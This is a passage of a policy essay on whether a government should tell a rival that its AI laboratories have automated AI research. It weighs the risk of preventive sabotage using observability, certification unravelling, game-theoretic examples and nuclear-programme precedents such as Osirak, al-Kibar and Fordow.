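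Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would back the promise with better intelligence, enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. This includes dispersing and concealing parts of the AI industry and protecting hospitals, power grids and other services. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend a strategy that relies on resilience.

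A promise not to attack would make it safer to send a capability notice, although a rival would be most tempted to break that promise when the sender automates AI research. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone. Resilience would protect the sender even if the promise failed. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, so a government that wanted this protection would do better to build it years before it had anything to announce.

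Mazarr's case for restraint depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers one state absolute dominance. He thinks leaders will see this and stay calm. He concedes that this could change if a single profound threshold forced one side to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. A rival told that AI research had been automated might believe such a threshold had been crossed, even if the laboratory had reached that point gradually.

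## What a rival can learn without being told

A rival might also come to believe that the crossing has happened without any notice. Premise 4 of the argument for silence is that a capability notice makes the rival more confident of this. How much more confident depends on observability, meaning how much a state can learn about a rival's AI progress without being told. If Chinese spies had already read an American laboratory's internal messages, Beijing would learn very little from a notice from Washington.

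### What outsiders can see

A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not who is choosing the experiments inside it. A rival's other sources also have gaps. The entries in the table are rough judgments.

| What the rival looks at | How it could find out | What it would learn about automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, power and chips | Satellite photographs, energy use, supply chains | How much research a company could run, but not who is doing it |
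| Hiring | Job advertisements, movements of researchers | Little, since a hiring freeze could mean automation or a shortage of money |
| Released models | Testing them | The least that the company's internal models can do |
| Better algorithms | Publications, insiders, hacking | Possibly a lot, but often late |
| Models used only internally | Insiders, hacking | A lot, if the spies get in |
| Share of research done by AI | The company's own figures, insiders, hacking | Roughly what a notice would say |

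Computing power is a poor guide even to which models a company is working on. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence about the model's cyber abilities. In the training work analysed in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Astra-class models received 59.2% less computing power over the following week and other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the cut.

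If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, their use fell by about 59 while the other models' use rose by about 50. That rise was 17.2% of the roughly 293 units the other models had been using, so the total fell from 393 units to 384, or about 2%. An analyst watching the data centres' electricity use would probably have noticed nothing, even though OpenAI had more than halved this work on its most advanced model.

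A rival's companies may know the released models very well. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the output of a more capable one. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies think the companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) since at least late 2024. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation "groundless".

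If the agencies are right, these companies know in detail what American models can do. But they can only query models that are available to customers, so their queries wouldn't reveal whether a better model was already running the experiments inside the laboratory.

### The dispute over observability

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold calls poor observability a critical weakness of MAIM. He worries about mistakes in both directions. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, even though China was only planning a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, letting China reach superintelligence first.

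Arnold thinks such mistakes are likely because chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. New algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data could matter as much. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and in many places at once, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models. Better spying could make things worse, because a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal the secrets needed to catch up.

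His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models, and attributed this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

The American agencies have since offered a different explanation. They say DeepSeek used output from American models to help train R1, and that its reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of that data. If so, R1 is weaker evidence that algorithms can cause surprises. But it still supports Arnold's point about counting chips, because a chip count would also have missed large-scale copying.

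Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side thinks its rival would attack if it suspected that side of being close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Silence does little to prevent this kind of preemptive attack, because suspicion is enough to start the spiral.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold as they answer Rehman and colleagues, saying that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

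They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't give any state better intelligence about its rivals. But a state that has threatened to sabotage a recursion has to decide whether one is happening, whereas a state that has made no such threat can remain unsure for longer. A mistake is therefore more dangerous under MAIM. Arnold also doubts that AI-assisted inspections will be ready in time to help, since the tools don't exist yet.

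Premise 4 is strongest if Arnold is right, because a notice has the most effect on a rival that can't find out for itself. But he and his critics agree that security at American laboratories is lax, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a well-resourced state could obtain their information. A rival might miss an American crossing in satellite photographs but find it fairly easily in stolen email. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be much harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. Washington would probably learn more from a Chinese notice than Beijing would from an American one.

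### The announcements of September 2026

American companies provided a partial test of premise 4 in September 2026, without meaning to. On 6 September OpenAI announced its automated research intern and published an account of its progress that *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls unusually granular. For example, before June OpenAI's AI agents worked less in total than its human researchers, but by mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Satellites could not have detected this change. On 17 September Anthropic published its automation index.

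Between the two announcements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

These posts informed Beijing as well as the American public. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, appeared at 7:19 on the morning of 18 September, when it was still Thursday afternoon in San Francisco. It gave the 26% figure, explained how Anthropic had arrived at it, and noted that none of the work measured was fully autonomous, so a Chinese official could learn all this without spying.

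China's public response was mostly about Amodei's demands about China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he had asked Washington not to sell the country powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the executive's essay a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, came closest to expressing fear of American AI when he warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten political security and critical information infrastructure. None of these reported remarks mentions automated AI research.

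The American government didn't treat the announcements as an emergency either. President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. By 20 September his Treasury secretary was telling reporters about a proposed system for notifying China of AI incidents.

The accusations about distillation came two days after OpenAI's post, but they concerned conduct going back to 2024, so they were hardly a response to it. However, the agencies also recommended something close to sabotage. They advised American companies to limit the depth of reasoning in answers to suspected distillers, or to switch them to less capable models without telling them. Companies would be defending their own services, but a Chinese model trained on those answers could turn out worse than its developers expected. The argument for silence is about attacks on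 the leader, whereas here the leader's government was encouraging interference with companies trying to catch up.

These press reports describe statements, accusations and talks, but none mentions a government attacking an AI laboratory. This is only weak evidence that no sabotage took place, because the victim of a covert attack might mistake it for a software fault or prefer not to publicise it.

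### Explaining the lack of a visible attack

The simplest explanation is that nobody had automated AI research yet, and the companies were reporting progress towards it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any area it measured. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities.

This explanation has the best support, but it may be incomplete, because a state considering a preventive attack wants to act before its rival becomes strong. OpenAI had set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. If Chinese leaders believed that forecast, they had about 18 months to attack, though they could also use that time to gather evidence or catch up.

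Beijing may not have believed the companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a possible public share offering, so Mueller's point about companies promoting AI to investors applies here. The Global Times editorial also showed distrust of Amodei's motives. But someone can think Amodei wants to contain China and still accept Anthropic's figures.

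It's also possible that China took the announcements seriously but feared retaliation. The lack of attacks can't show this, because neither a deterred government nor an indifferent one would attack. But officials in a deterred China might at least have protested about automated research or hinted at a red line. An attack could also have hurt Chinese companies if they were learning as much from American models as the agencies claim.

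Or the argument for silence may be wrong about how a rival reacts to such news. The Straits Times describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge and says Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A government that expects to catch up has less to lose by waiting, and Beijing's complaints about chip controls fit this explanation fairly well.

September's events are only weak evidence against the theory that rivals attack when they learn of automated research. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance and thinks that, even if it is right, news of partial progress had only a 5% chance of provoking a visible attack within weeks. Seeing no attack should lower their 50% to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%.

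Now suppose the companies had announced full automation, and the theory implied a 60% chance of a visible attack. Seeing no attack would lower the probability that the theory is true from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. That would be a serious test of the theory, but it hasn't happened yet.

### What an official notice adds

If Anthropic one day announced that Claude was doing all of its research autonomously, Beijing could read about it on the company's website. An official notice from Washington would still be more credible, because a company can attract investors and staff by claiming progress, while a government that reports that AI research has been automated may be inviting an attack. Washington could be bluffing, perhaps to frighten Beijing into a deal, but that would be dangerous.

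Odds can express the difference in authority between a company's claim and a government's notice. Suppose the rival thinks a crossing 40% likely, or odds of 2 to 3. If a company is three times as likely to claim full automation when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 6 to 3, or 67%. In the earlier example, a government notice raised the rival's confidence from 40% to 95%. To justify that increase, a government would have to be about 28 times as likely to send a notice when the crossing had happened as when it hadn't.

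Two of the attack thresholds calculated earlier were 50% and 62.5%. The company's claim alone would take the rival past either one, so official silence would not prevent an attack. The notice would change the rival's decision only if the threshold lay between 67% and 95%.

A notice could also give a date. Anthropic's index covers a gradual change, and the company published its August figure in mid-September. If Washington named the day on which it judged the crossing had happened, Beijing could work out how long the American laboratory had been ahead and estimate how much time it had left to act.

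Telling a rival also creates common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two governments if each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose Chinese spies discover that an American laboratory has automated its research, but Washington doesn't know they have found out. Chinese leaders can decide to do nothing, and nobody outside a small circle will know they had a decision to make. But once Beijing has acknowledged an official notice, Washington can see that Beijing knows and is doing nothing. Chinese leaders may then feel they have to respond to avoid looking weak.

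A company's post doesn't put a rival in the same position, because Beijing can dismiss it as advertising and Washington can distance itself from it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" in the same week that Anthropic published its figures. He wasn't talking about the figures, but a Chinese official who wanted to ignore them could have cited his remark.

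Accusations of distillation also came first from a company and then from the US government. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) notes that Anthropic accused Chinese companies in February, and a White House official did so in July. In September the three agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Beijing could leave Chinese companies to answer a company's complaint, but it would find it harder to ignore an official claim about its own conduct.

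Common knowledge can also make a peaceful response easier. A government that learns of a crossing from a spy can't easily mention it in talks without endangering the spy. After an official notice, its diplomats can ask how the laboratory controls its AI systems, demand limits on the research or offer a deal. The notice would put more pressure on Chinese leaders to act, but it would also give them more alternatives to an attack.

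### Whether a state could keep its companies quiet

A government that wanted to hide that its AI research had been automated would also have to stop its companies from announcing it. In the United States, OpenAI has promised to keep reporting its progress towards recursive self-improvement, within the limits of security and trade secrets, and thinks the law should require all AI companies to track theirs publicly. Anthropic intends to publish its figures regularly so that the public and governments can see how fast AI is developing.

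More people outside the companies may soon know what happens inside them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work there with access similar to an employee's. Employees can also go public, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September and warned on social media that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

To keep a crossing secret, Washington would have to stop companies from publishing regular progress figures, restrict the evaluators, and control what current and former employees say and what companies tell their investors. This would achieve little unless the laboratories also improved their security, because Beijing could still learn of the crossing from stolen email. The government would also need to start well before the crossing, because people would notice if a company that had reported its progress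 every few months suddenly stopped.

A company that kept selling its latest AI models would also keep showing rivals roughly how capable it was. If it stopped, it would lose revenue that helps pay for its research, and its customers would wonder why.

China could probably hide the automation of its AI research more easily than the United States could. Arnold notes in AI Frontiers that China's leading AI companies have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time. The state also faces far fewer restrictions on watching its own citizens. If Washington sent no notice while American companies kept publishing their progress, it would withhold little more than official confirmation.

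## Whether silence protects a state

Premise 5 of the argument for silence is that saying nothing raises a rival's confidence that a state has automated AI research less than a notice would. This is nearly always true, because a notice gives the rival evidence that silence doesn't. But silence protects the state only while the rival's confidence stays below the level at which it would attack.

With the 25% threshold from the earlier sabotage example, the outcome depends on how suspicious the rival is before anyone speaks and on whether the state has automated its AI research.

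| Rival's belief if the state says nothing | The state has crossed | The state has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Silence is safe, and a notice provokes an attack | Silence is safe |
| 30% | The rival attacks with or without a notice | Silence brings an attack, and only a credible statement that the state has not crossed prevents it |

The argument for silence applies to a state that has automated its AI research and whose rival puts the chance of this at 15%. Silence leads to an attack on a state that hasn't automated its research if its rival puts the chance at 30%, even though the state has done nothing the rival objects to. If the 30% estimate is accurate, seven in ten attacks made at that level of suspicion would hit states that hadn't automated their research.

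Even at 15%, silence wouldn't stop the cheap, covert kind of sabotage, which had a threshold of only 12.5%.

### When a missing statement becomes an admission

A state that is suspected of automating its AI research but hasn't done so would like to say so. Suppose the United States and China agree that each will certify every three months that it has not automated its AI research, and that inspectors can check. If the certificates arrive on time for two years and then one state misses one, the other learns almost as much as it would from a capability notice.

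Economists call this process unravelling. The idea goes back to two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's on warranties and what sellers disclose about quality, and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Both are about what buyers should conclude when a seller who could prove a product's quality keeps quiet.

In a simple example, ten used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. Each owner knows what the car is worth and can prove it for free with a mechanic's report. If nobody shows a report, buyers will pay the average, $5,500, for any of them. The owners of the five cars worth more than that therefore show their reports. Buyers now know that the other five cars are worth $3,000 on average, so the owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars show theirs too. This continues until only the owner of the $1,000 car has nothing to gain from a report, and buyers take silence as proof that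 a car is the worst one.

A state either has automated AI research or hasn't, so the process takes only one step. If every state that hasn't automated it certifies that fact, only the states that have will stay silent. Silence then raises a rival's confidence that a state has automated AI research as much as a notice would, so premise 5 is false.

Even partial unravelling can be dangerous. Let *p* be the rival's belief, before the certificate is due, that the state has crossed, and let *f* be the chance that a state that hasn't crossed would certify. If a state that has crossed never certifies, the rival's belief after silence is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). The table uses *p* = 15%.

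| Chance that a state which has not crossed would certify | Rival's belief after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 47% | about 25% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% |

Once the rival expects innocent states to certify about half the time, silence is enough to take it past the 25% threshold.

A government could avoid this trap by never starting to certify that it hasn't automated AI research, but whether it should depends on how much its rival already suspects. If the rival sees a 15% chance that the state has automated AI research, a state that never certifies is safe, while one in a fully reliable certification scheme faces a 15% chance of having to fall silent and being attacked. If the rival sees a 30% chance, a state that never certifies is certain to be attacked, and joining the scheme cuts that risk to 30%. A government that expects suspicion to grow as its AI industry advances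 therefore has a reason to start certifying early. Once it has automated AI research, it can no longer certify honestly.

### What keeps silence ambiguous

In practice, several things could stop rivals from reading silence as an admission. The most obvious is that states can lie. Car buyers trust a mechanic's report, but no inspectorate yet exists that could confirm whether people or AI systems are designing the experiments in an American or Chinese laboratory. If a state that has automated its AI research can deny it as easily as one that hasn't, a denial is worthless as evidence, so its absence means little.

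The checks may not need to be very good, though. If every state certifies and inspectors catch half of the false certificates, a rival that began at 30% would drop to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%, after seeing a certificate that passed. That is below the 25% threshold. A rival that began at 60% would drop only to 43%, and inspectors would have to catch about 78% of false certificates to bring it below the threshold. So weak verification could protect a state from a rival that is mildly suspicious, but not from one that is already fairly sure.

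Silence is also ambiguous if the government may not know whether its AI research has been automated. With thresholds as vague as the companies' own, a missing certificate could mean that officials are still arguing about whether the definition applies. If a rival initially puts the chance of automation at 15%, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the other government can't tell, silence raises its estimate of automation to about 23%. The ambiguity protects the state less as the delay continues, because officials who are unsure would be expected to settle the question eventually.

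Silence also reveals less when a government has other reasons for secrecy. It might refuse inspectors to protect its companies' trade secrets, or because the same data centres do military work. It could also make a rule of never commenting. For decades the US Navy has declined to confirm or deny that any particular ship carries nuclear weapons, and the refusal reveals little because the Navy gives the same answer for ships that carry none. But a government with such a rule has to follow it even when the truth would calm its rival.

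### How uncertainty can cause a war

A state that hasn't automated AI research may still be attacked if its rival can't be sure of that. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the state knows that investing would bring a preventive war and so doesn't invest. If the state can hide the investment, it is tempted to present its rival with a *fait accompli*. The rival knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

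An invented example shows why neither side can stick to one choice. Compared with not trying, secretly automating AI research is worth 40 to a state if nobody attacks and -60 if its rival does. The rival's attack threshold is still 25%. If the rival never attacked, the state would always automate, which would give the rival a reason to attack. But if the rival always attacked, the state would never automate, so the rival would have no reason to attack.

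The two are in balance only when neither can predict what the other will do. The state automates 25% of the time, which leaves the rival exactly at its threshold for attacking. The rival attacks 40% of the time, which makes the expected value of automating 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0. In 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of cases, the rival attacks a state that hasn't automated, and in 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%, the state automates and isn't attacked. If the rival could see whether the state had automated, the state wouldn't automate and the rival wouldn't attack.

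This is a strong argument against secrecy, but it applies only before a state automates its AI research. Transparency keeps the peace by persuading a state not to start. The government in the opening case has a laboratory that has already automated its research, so it is too late to deter it, and telling the truth now would only provoke the attack.

The model also fits AI research imperfectly. A government decides to build a bomb, whereas a company may automate its research one task at a time because each step saves money. This makes automation more like economic growth, which Debs and Monteiro treat separately. The threat of attack might not deter a country from automating AI research unless its government first restrains its own companies.

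Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power, and has them estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models without this uncertainty. A rival might be sure that an American laboratory had automated its research and still wait, because it couldn't tell how much power would follow. A capability notice removes the rival's doubt about whether research has been automated, a doubt that can get an innocent state attacked. It leaves most of the doubt about how much automation will achieve, which gives everyone a reason to hold back.

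### Whether clarity makes states safer

In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or where their red lines are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that rapid development that rivals can observe might be safer than slow development in secret.

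She has moderate openness in mind. Other governments and leading companies could see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs, but not the code or the data. She also hopes AGI itself would help by simulating how a blockade or a round of sanctions might escalate, which would give rival leaders similar expectations.

Kreps's case for clarity is convincing for a state that is less advanced than its rival fears. But clarity reassures a rival only if the state has not automated AI research. A rival that puts the chance of automation at 30% and plans to attack will call off the attack if it learns that there has been none, while one that puts the chance at 15% and is holding back will attack if it learns that automation has happened. Kreps treats misreading as the main cause of war, but the commitment problem can cause a war even when nobody has misread anything. The years from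 1945 to 1962 are also mixed evidence for her view, because uncertainty was deep and yet neither superpower attacked the other.

Kreps admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. She thinks China might decide it is better off keeping its progress secret, so she proposes opening up in small, verifiable steps. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, objects to the speed of AI development. He argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Racing through the ambiguous period might shorten it, but a state that did so could reach the end knowing less about how to control what it had built.

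### When it pays to reveal a capability

Military planners have faced a similar choice for decades, between revealing a capability and hiding it. Some weapons work only while the enemy doesn't know about them, but a secret weapon can't deter anyone. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but tells no one about it.

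They suggest that governments ask how unique the capability is and how easily the enemy could counter it. East German intelligence sources claimed that in the early 1980s the United States had an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, for disrupting Soviet command systems. The Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the flaws it relied on, so concealment was the obvious choice. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet voice traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept this traffic was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would probably be slow to change their procedures.

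Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), apply the idea to long peacetime competitions. States are more likely to reveal a secret capability when others might be able to duplicate it and when the adversary may not be able to respond effectively.

The first state to automate its AI research should keep quiet, because no other state would have the capability yet and its rival would have an obvious response, sabotage. The advice would change if the state dispersed its research across many protected sites, or if the rival were about to automate its own research anyway. A government following this advice might therefore stay silent for some months, then announce that it had automated its research once an attack could achieve little.

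News of automated AI research is less useful to a rival than the secrets in Green and Long's examples. When a spy ring told Moscow how well the Americans could track Soviet submarines, the Soviets learned to make quieter ones, and the United States took years to recover part of its tracking ability. Knowing that a laboratory has automated its research doesn't enable a rival to stop it without breaking in or blowing something up.

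Revealing the Doomsday Machine would have deterred an attack because the machine was ready to go off. An automated laboratory would make a state more powerful later, so a rival that learned of it could reasonably conclude that it should act before then. Announcing the laboratory deters an attack only if the research has already produced something the state could use in retaliation, such as cyberweapons.

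A state can choose something between silence and full disclosure. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests telling influential audiences what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data that would help an enemy defeat it. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. A notice that AI research has been automated could similarly leave out methods and locations, but it would still give the rival a motive to attack.

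Revealing a capability can also help others copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. A rival's AI laboratories would benefit just from knowing that full automation was possible and that an approach much like their own had worked.

### What happened to nuclear programmes

Several states have had to decide how much to say about nuclear weapons, though none has yet had to decide whether to announce automated AI research. In the nuclear cases, too, rivals feared a sudden shift in power, and they sometimes attacked to prevent it.

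| Case | What the state disclosed | What its rival knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945 | Truman told Stalin of an unusually destructive new weapon, without calling it atomic | Soviet spies had already reported on the bomb project | No attack, and a faster Soviet programme |
| Iraq's Osirak reactor | A civilian reactor under international safeguards | Where it was, though Israel didn't believe it was peaceful | Israel destroyed it in 1981 |
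| Syria's al-Kibar reactor | Nothing | Israel had discovered it | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Iraq, 2003 | It denied having banned weapons | The United States wrongly believed that it had them | Invasion |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site | Its existence, in 2009, after Western intelligence had found it | Its location and purpose | The United States bombed it in June 2025 |
| Israel | It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons | Its neighbours assume that it has them | Plans and failed attempts to hit its main nuclear site |
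| North Korea | It announced in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one in 2006 | The United States had suspected a weapons programme since the early 1990s | Sanctions, but no strike |

Disclosure didn't protect Iraq's Osirak reactor. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had it under safeguards that should have made military use difficult. But Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israeli leaders saw the Iraqi programme as a threat to their country's existence, partly because Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Inspectors could report what the reactor was doing, but not what Saddam Hussein would want to do with it later. A certificate that a laboratory hadn't automated its AI research would have the same weakness, since a laboratory that relied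 on human researchers in March might not in June.

Secrecy didn't protect al-Kibar either. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and, according to Global Security Review, had never declared the site to the IAEA. Secrecy may even have reduced the backlash against Israel. Many policymakers condemned the raid on Osirak, but Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the raid on al-Kibar. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and it could hardly complain about losing a reactor it had hidden. On the other hand, President George W. Bush had turned down Israel's request that the United States bomb the site, because he expected severe blowback from striking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification.

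Secrecy did protect parts of Iraq's nuclear programme. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities, but others escaped, partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were. This is probably the best nuclear evidence for staying silent. It concerns hiding facilities more than hiding progress, though, because the United States knew that Iraq had a nuclear programme and was already at war with it.

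South Africa also had some success with secrecy. Fuhrmann reports that in the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack a key South African plant. The United States wasn't interested, and the Soviet Union didn't attack because it couldn't find a partner. South Africa went on to build six bombs, and admitted it only in 1993, after taking them apart.

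The closest historical match for a state that hasn't automated AI research but faces a rival suspicious enough to attack is Iraq in 2003. Iraq told the United Nations in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons, which was essentially true, but the Bush administration didn't believe it. Iraq had obstructed inspectors in the past, and in 1993 the United States had hit one of its nuclear plants with missiles to punish it for failing to comply fully. Investigators later concluded that Saddam had also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, and the United States acted on that ambiguity. Historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered to Washington compared with its other motives, so a more credible denial might not have prevented the war.

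Iran declared Fordow in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders told the world about it. The declaration gave away little, since Western intelligence already knew about the site and it was buried in a mountain. L'Orient Today's *Nuclear sites in the Middle East targeted in the past* records that Israel began a 12-day war on 13 June 2025 and bombed several Iranian nuclear facilities, and that American aircraft struck Fordow and two other sites on 22 June. The attack on Fordow came nearly 16 years after the declaration, so the declaration can hardly have triggered it.

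Another Iranian announcement came much closer to the war. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site. Israel attacked that night. Despite the timing, the announcement at most made the attack easier to justify, because no air force plans an operation of that size in a few hours. The Israeli military called the operation "preemptive", though The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that the prime minister's speech pointed towards preventive self-defence.

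The states that revealed finished weapons were safer than those still working on them. The United States had tested a bomb eight days before Truman told Stalin about it at the Potsdam conference, and the Soviet Union could not take it away. Stalin's spies had kept him informed for years, so he learned little from the remark except that Truman was now willing to mention the weapon. North Korea was in more danger in 1994, when it denied wanting a bomb and inspectors found irregularities at its plants, than after it claimed to have one. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

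Israel's neighbours have believed for decades that it has the bomb, even though it has not officially said so. Its ambiguity is often taken as proof that silence works, but it doesn't protect the reactor at Dimona by keeping rivals in doubt. Egypt had plans to destroy the reactor during the crisis of 1967, and Iraq fired missiles at it in 1991 but missed by a wide margin. Official silence does spare other governments from having to respond to an announcement.

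A state that told a rival it had automated AI research would be revealing a process that still needed time to produce military power, not a finished weapon. This would put it in the position of Iraq in 1981 rather than North Korea in 2006. The United States and China, however, already have nuclear weapons, an advantage Iraq lacked.

### What a larger dataset adds

Seven famous cases are a poor sample, because attacks usually become better known than decisions not to attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) used a broader sample in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. (Kreps also wrote the later work on the ambiguous period before AGI.) They collected every instance they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a country had attacked another state's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it, and tested statistically which circumstances made attacking or considering an attack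 more likely. Including attacks that governments considered and then abandoned makes the sample less biased towards dramatic events.

The risk rose when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the nuclear programme had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. This is fairly clear evidence that past conflict raises the risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but not the judgments about which plans counted as serious.

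In a 2009 working paper with the same title, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. A state that felt threatened enough by another's weapons would accept substantial costs. This finding weakens the case that fear of retaliation would protect an AI laboratory. But Fuhrmann's own survey includes counterexamples. The United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it thought the military costs were too high. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Her government's fear of condemnation was one reason India never carried out such a raid. A statistical average can miss such decisions, and the dataset concerns attacks on states without nuclear weapons, which were less able to retaliate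 than the United States or China would be.

None of the three risk factors is disclosure. If the nuclear pattern carries over, who announces automated AI research may matter more than whether anyone does. Canada would have little to fear from telling Washington. The United States and China have fought each other before, in Korea, and their interests diverge. Fuhrmann also points out that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. By that measure an announcement would be riskier for Beijing than for Washington, and silence more valuable to it. (The pattern may partly reflect who had the power to attack whom, since the United States and Israel account for so many of the strikes.)

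The number of attacks depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Fuhrmann finds that countries have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Doreen Horschig, writing in Lawfare, includes covert operations and counts 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassination was the most common method, ahead of airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. Researchers at Georgia Tech find that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. A government deciding whether to reveal its automated AI research should therefore worry about its researchers as well as its data centres. Attackers have often chosen quieter methods than bombing, and these methods have a lower threshold for use and are the hardest to prevent by staying silent.

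### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Even a complete list of nuclear cases would not settle whether secrecy protects a state. If three secret programmes in a row had escaped attack, the true attack rate could still be about 63%, because at that rate all three would escape about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The cases also differ in more than what the states disclosed. Osirak was a single reactor and the centre of Iraq's programme, whereas Iran's work was spread over several sites. North Korea could have retaliated by shelling Seoul. A researcher would need pairs of states that differ only in disclosure to isolate its effect, and there are none. The cases do show that neither openness nor secrecy is enough on its own to prevent an attack, since attackers have struck both declared and hidden sites.

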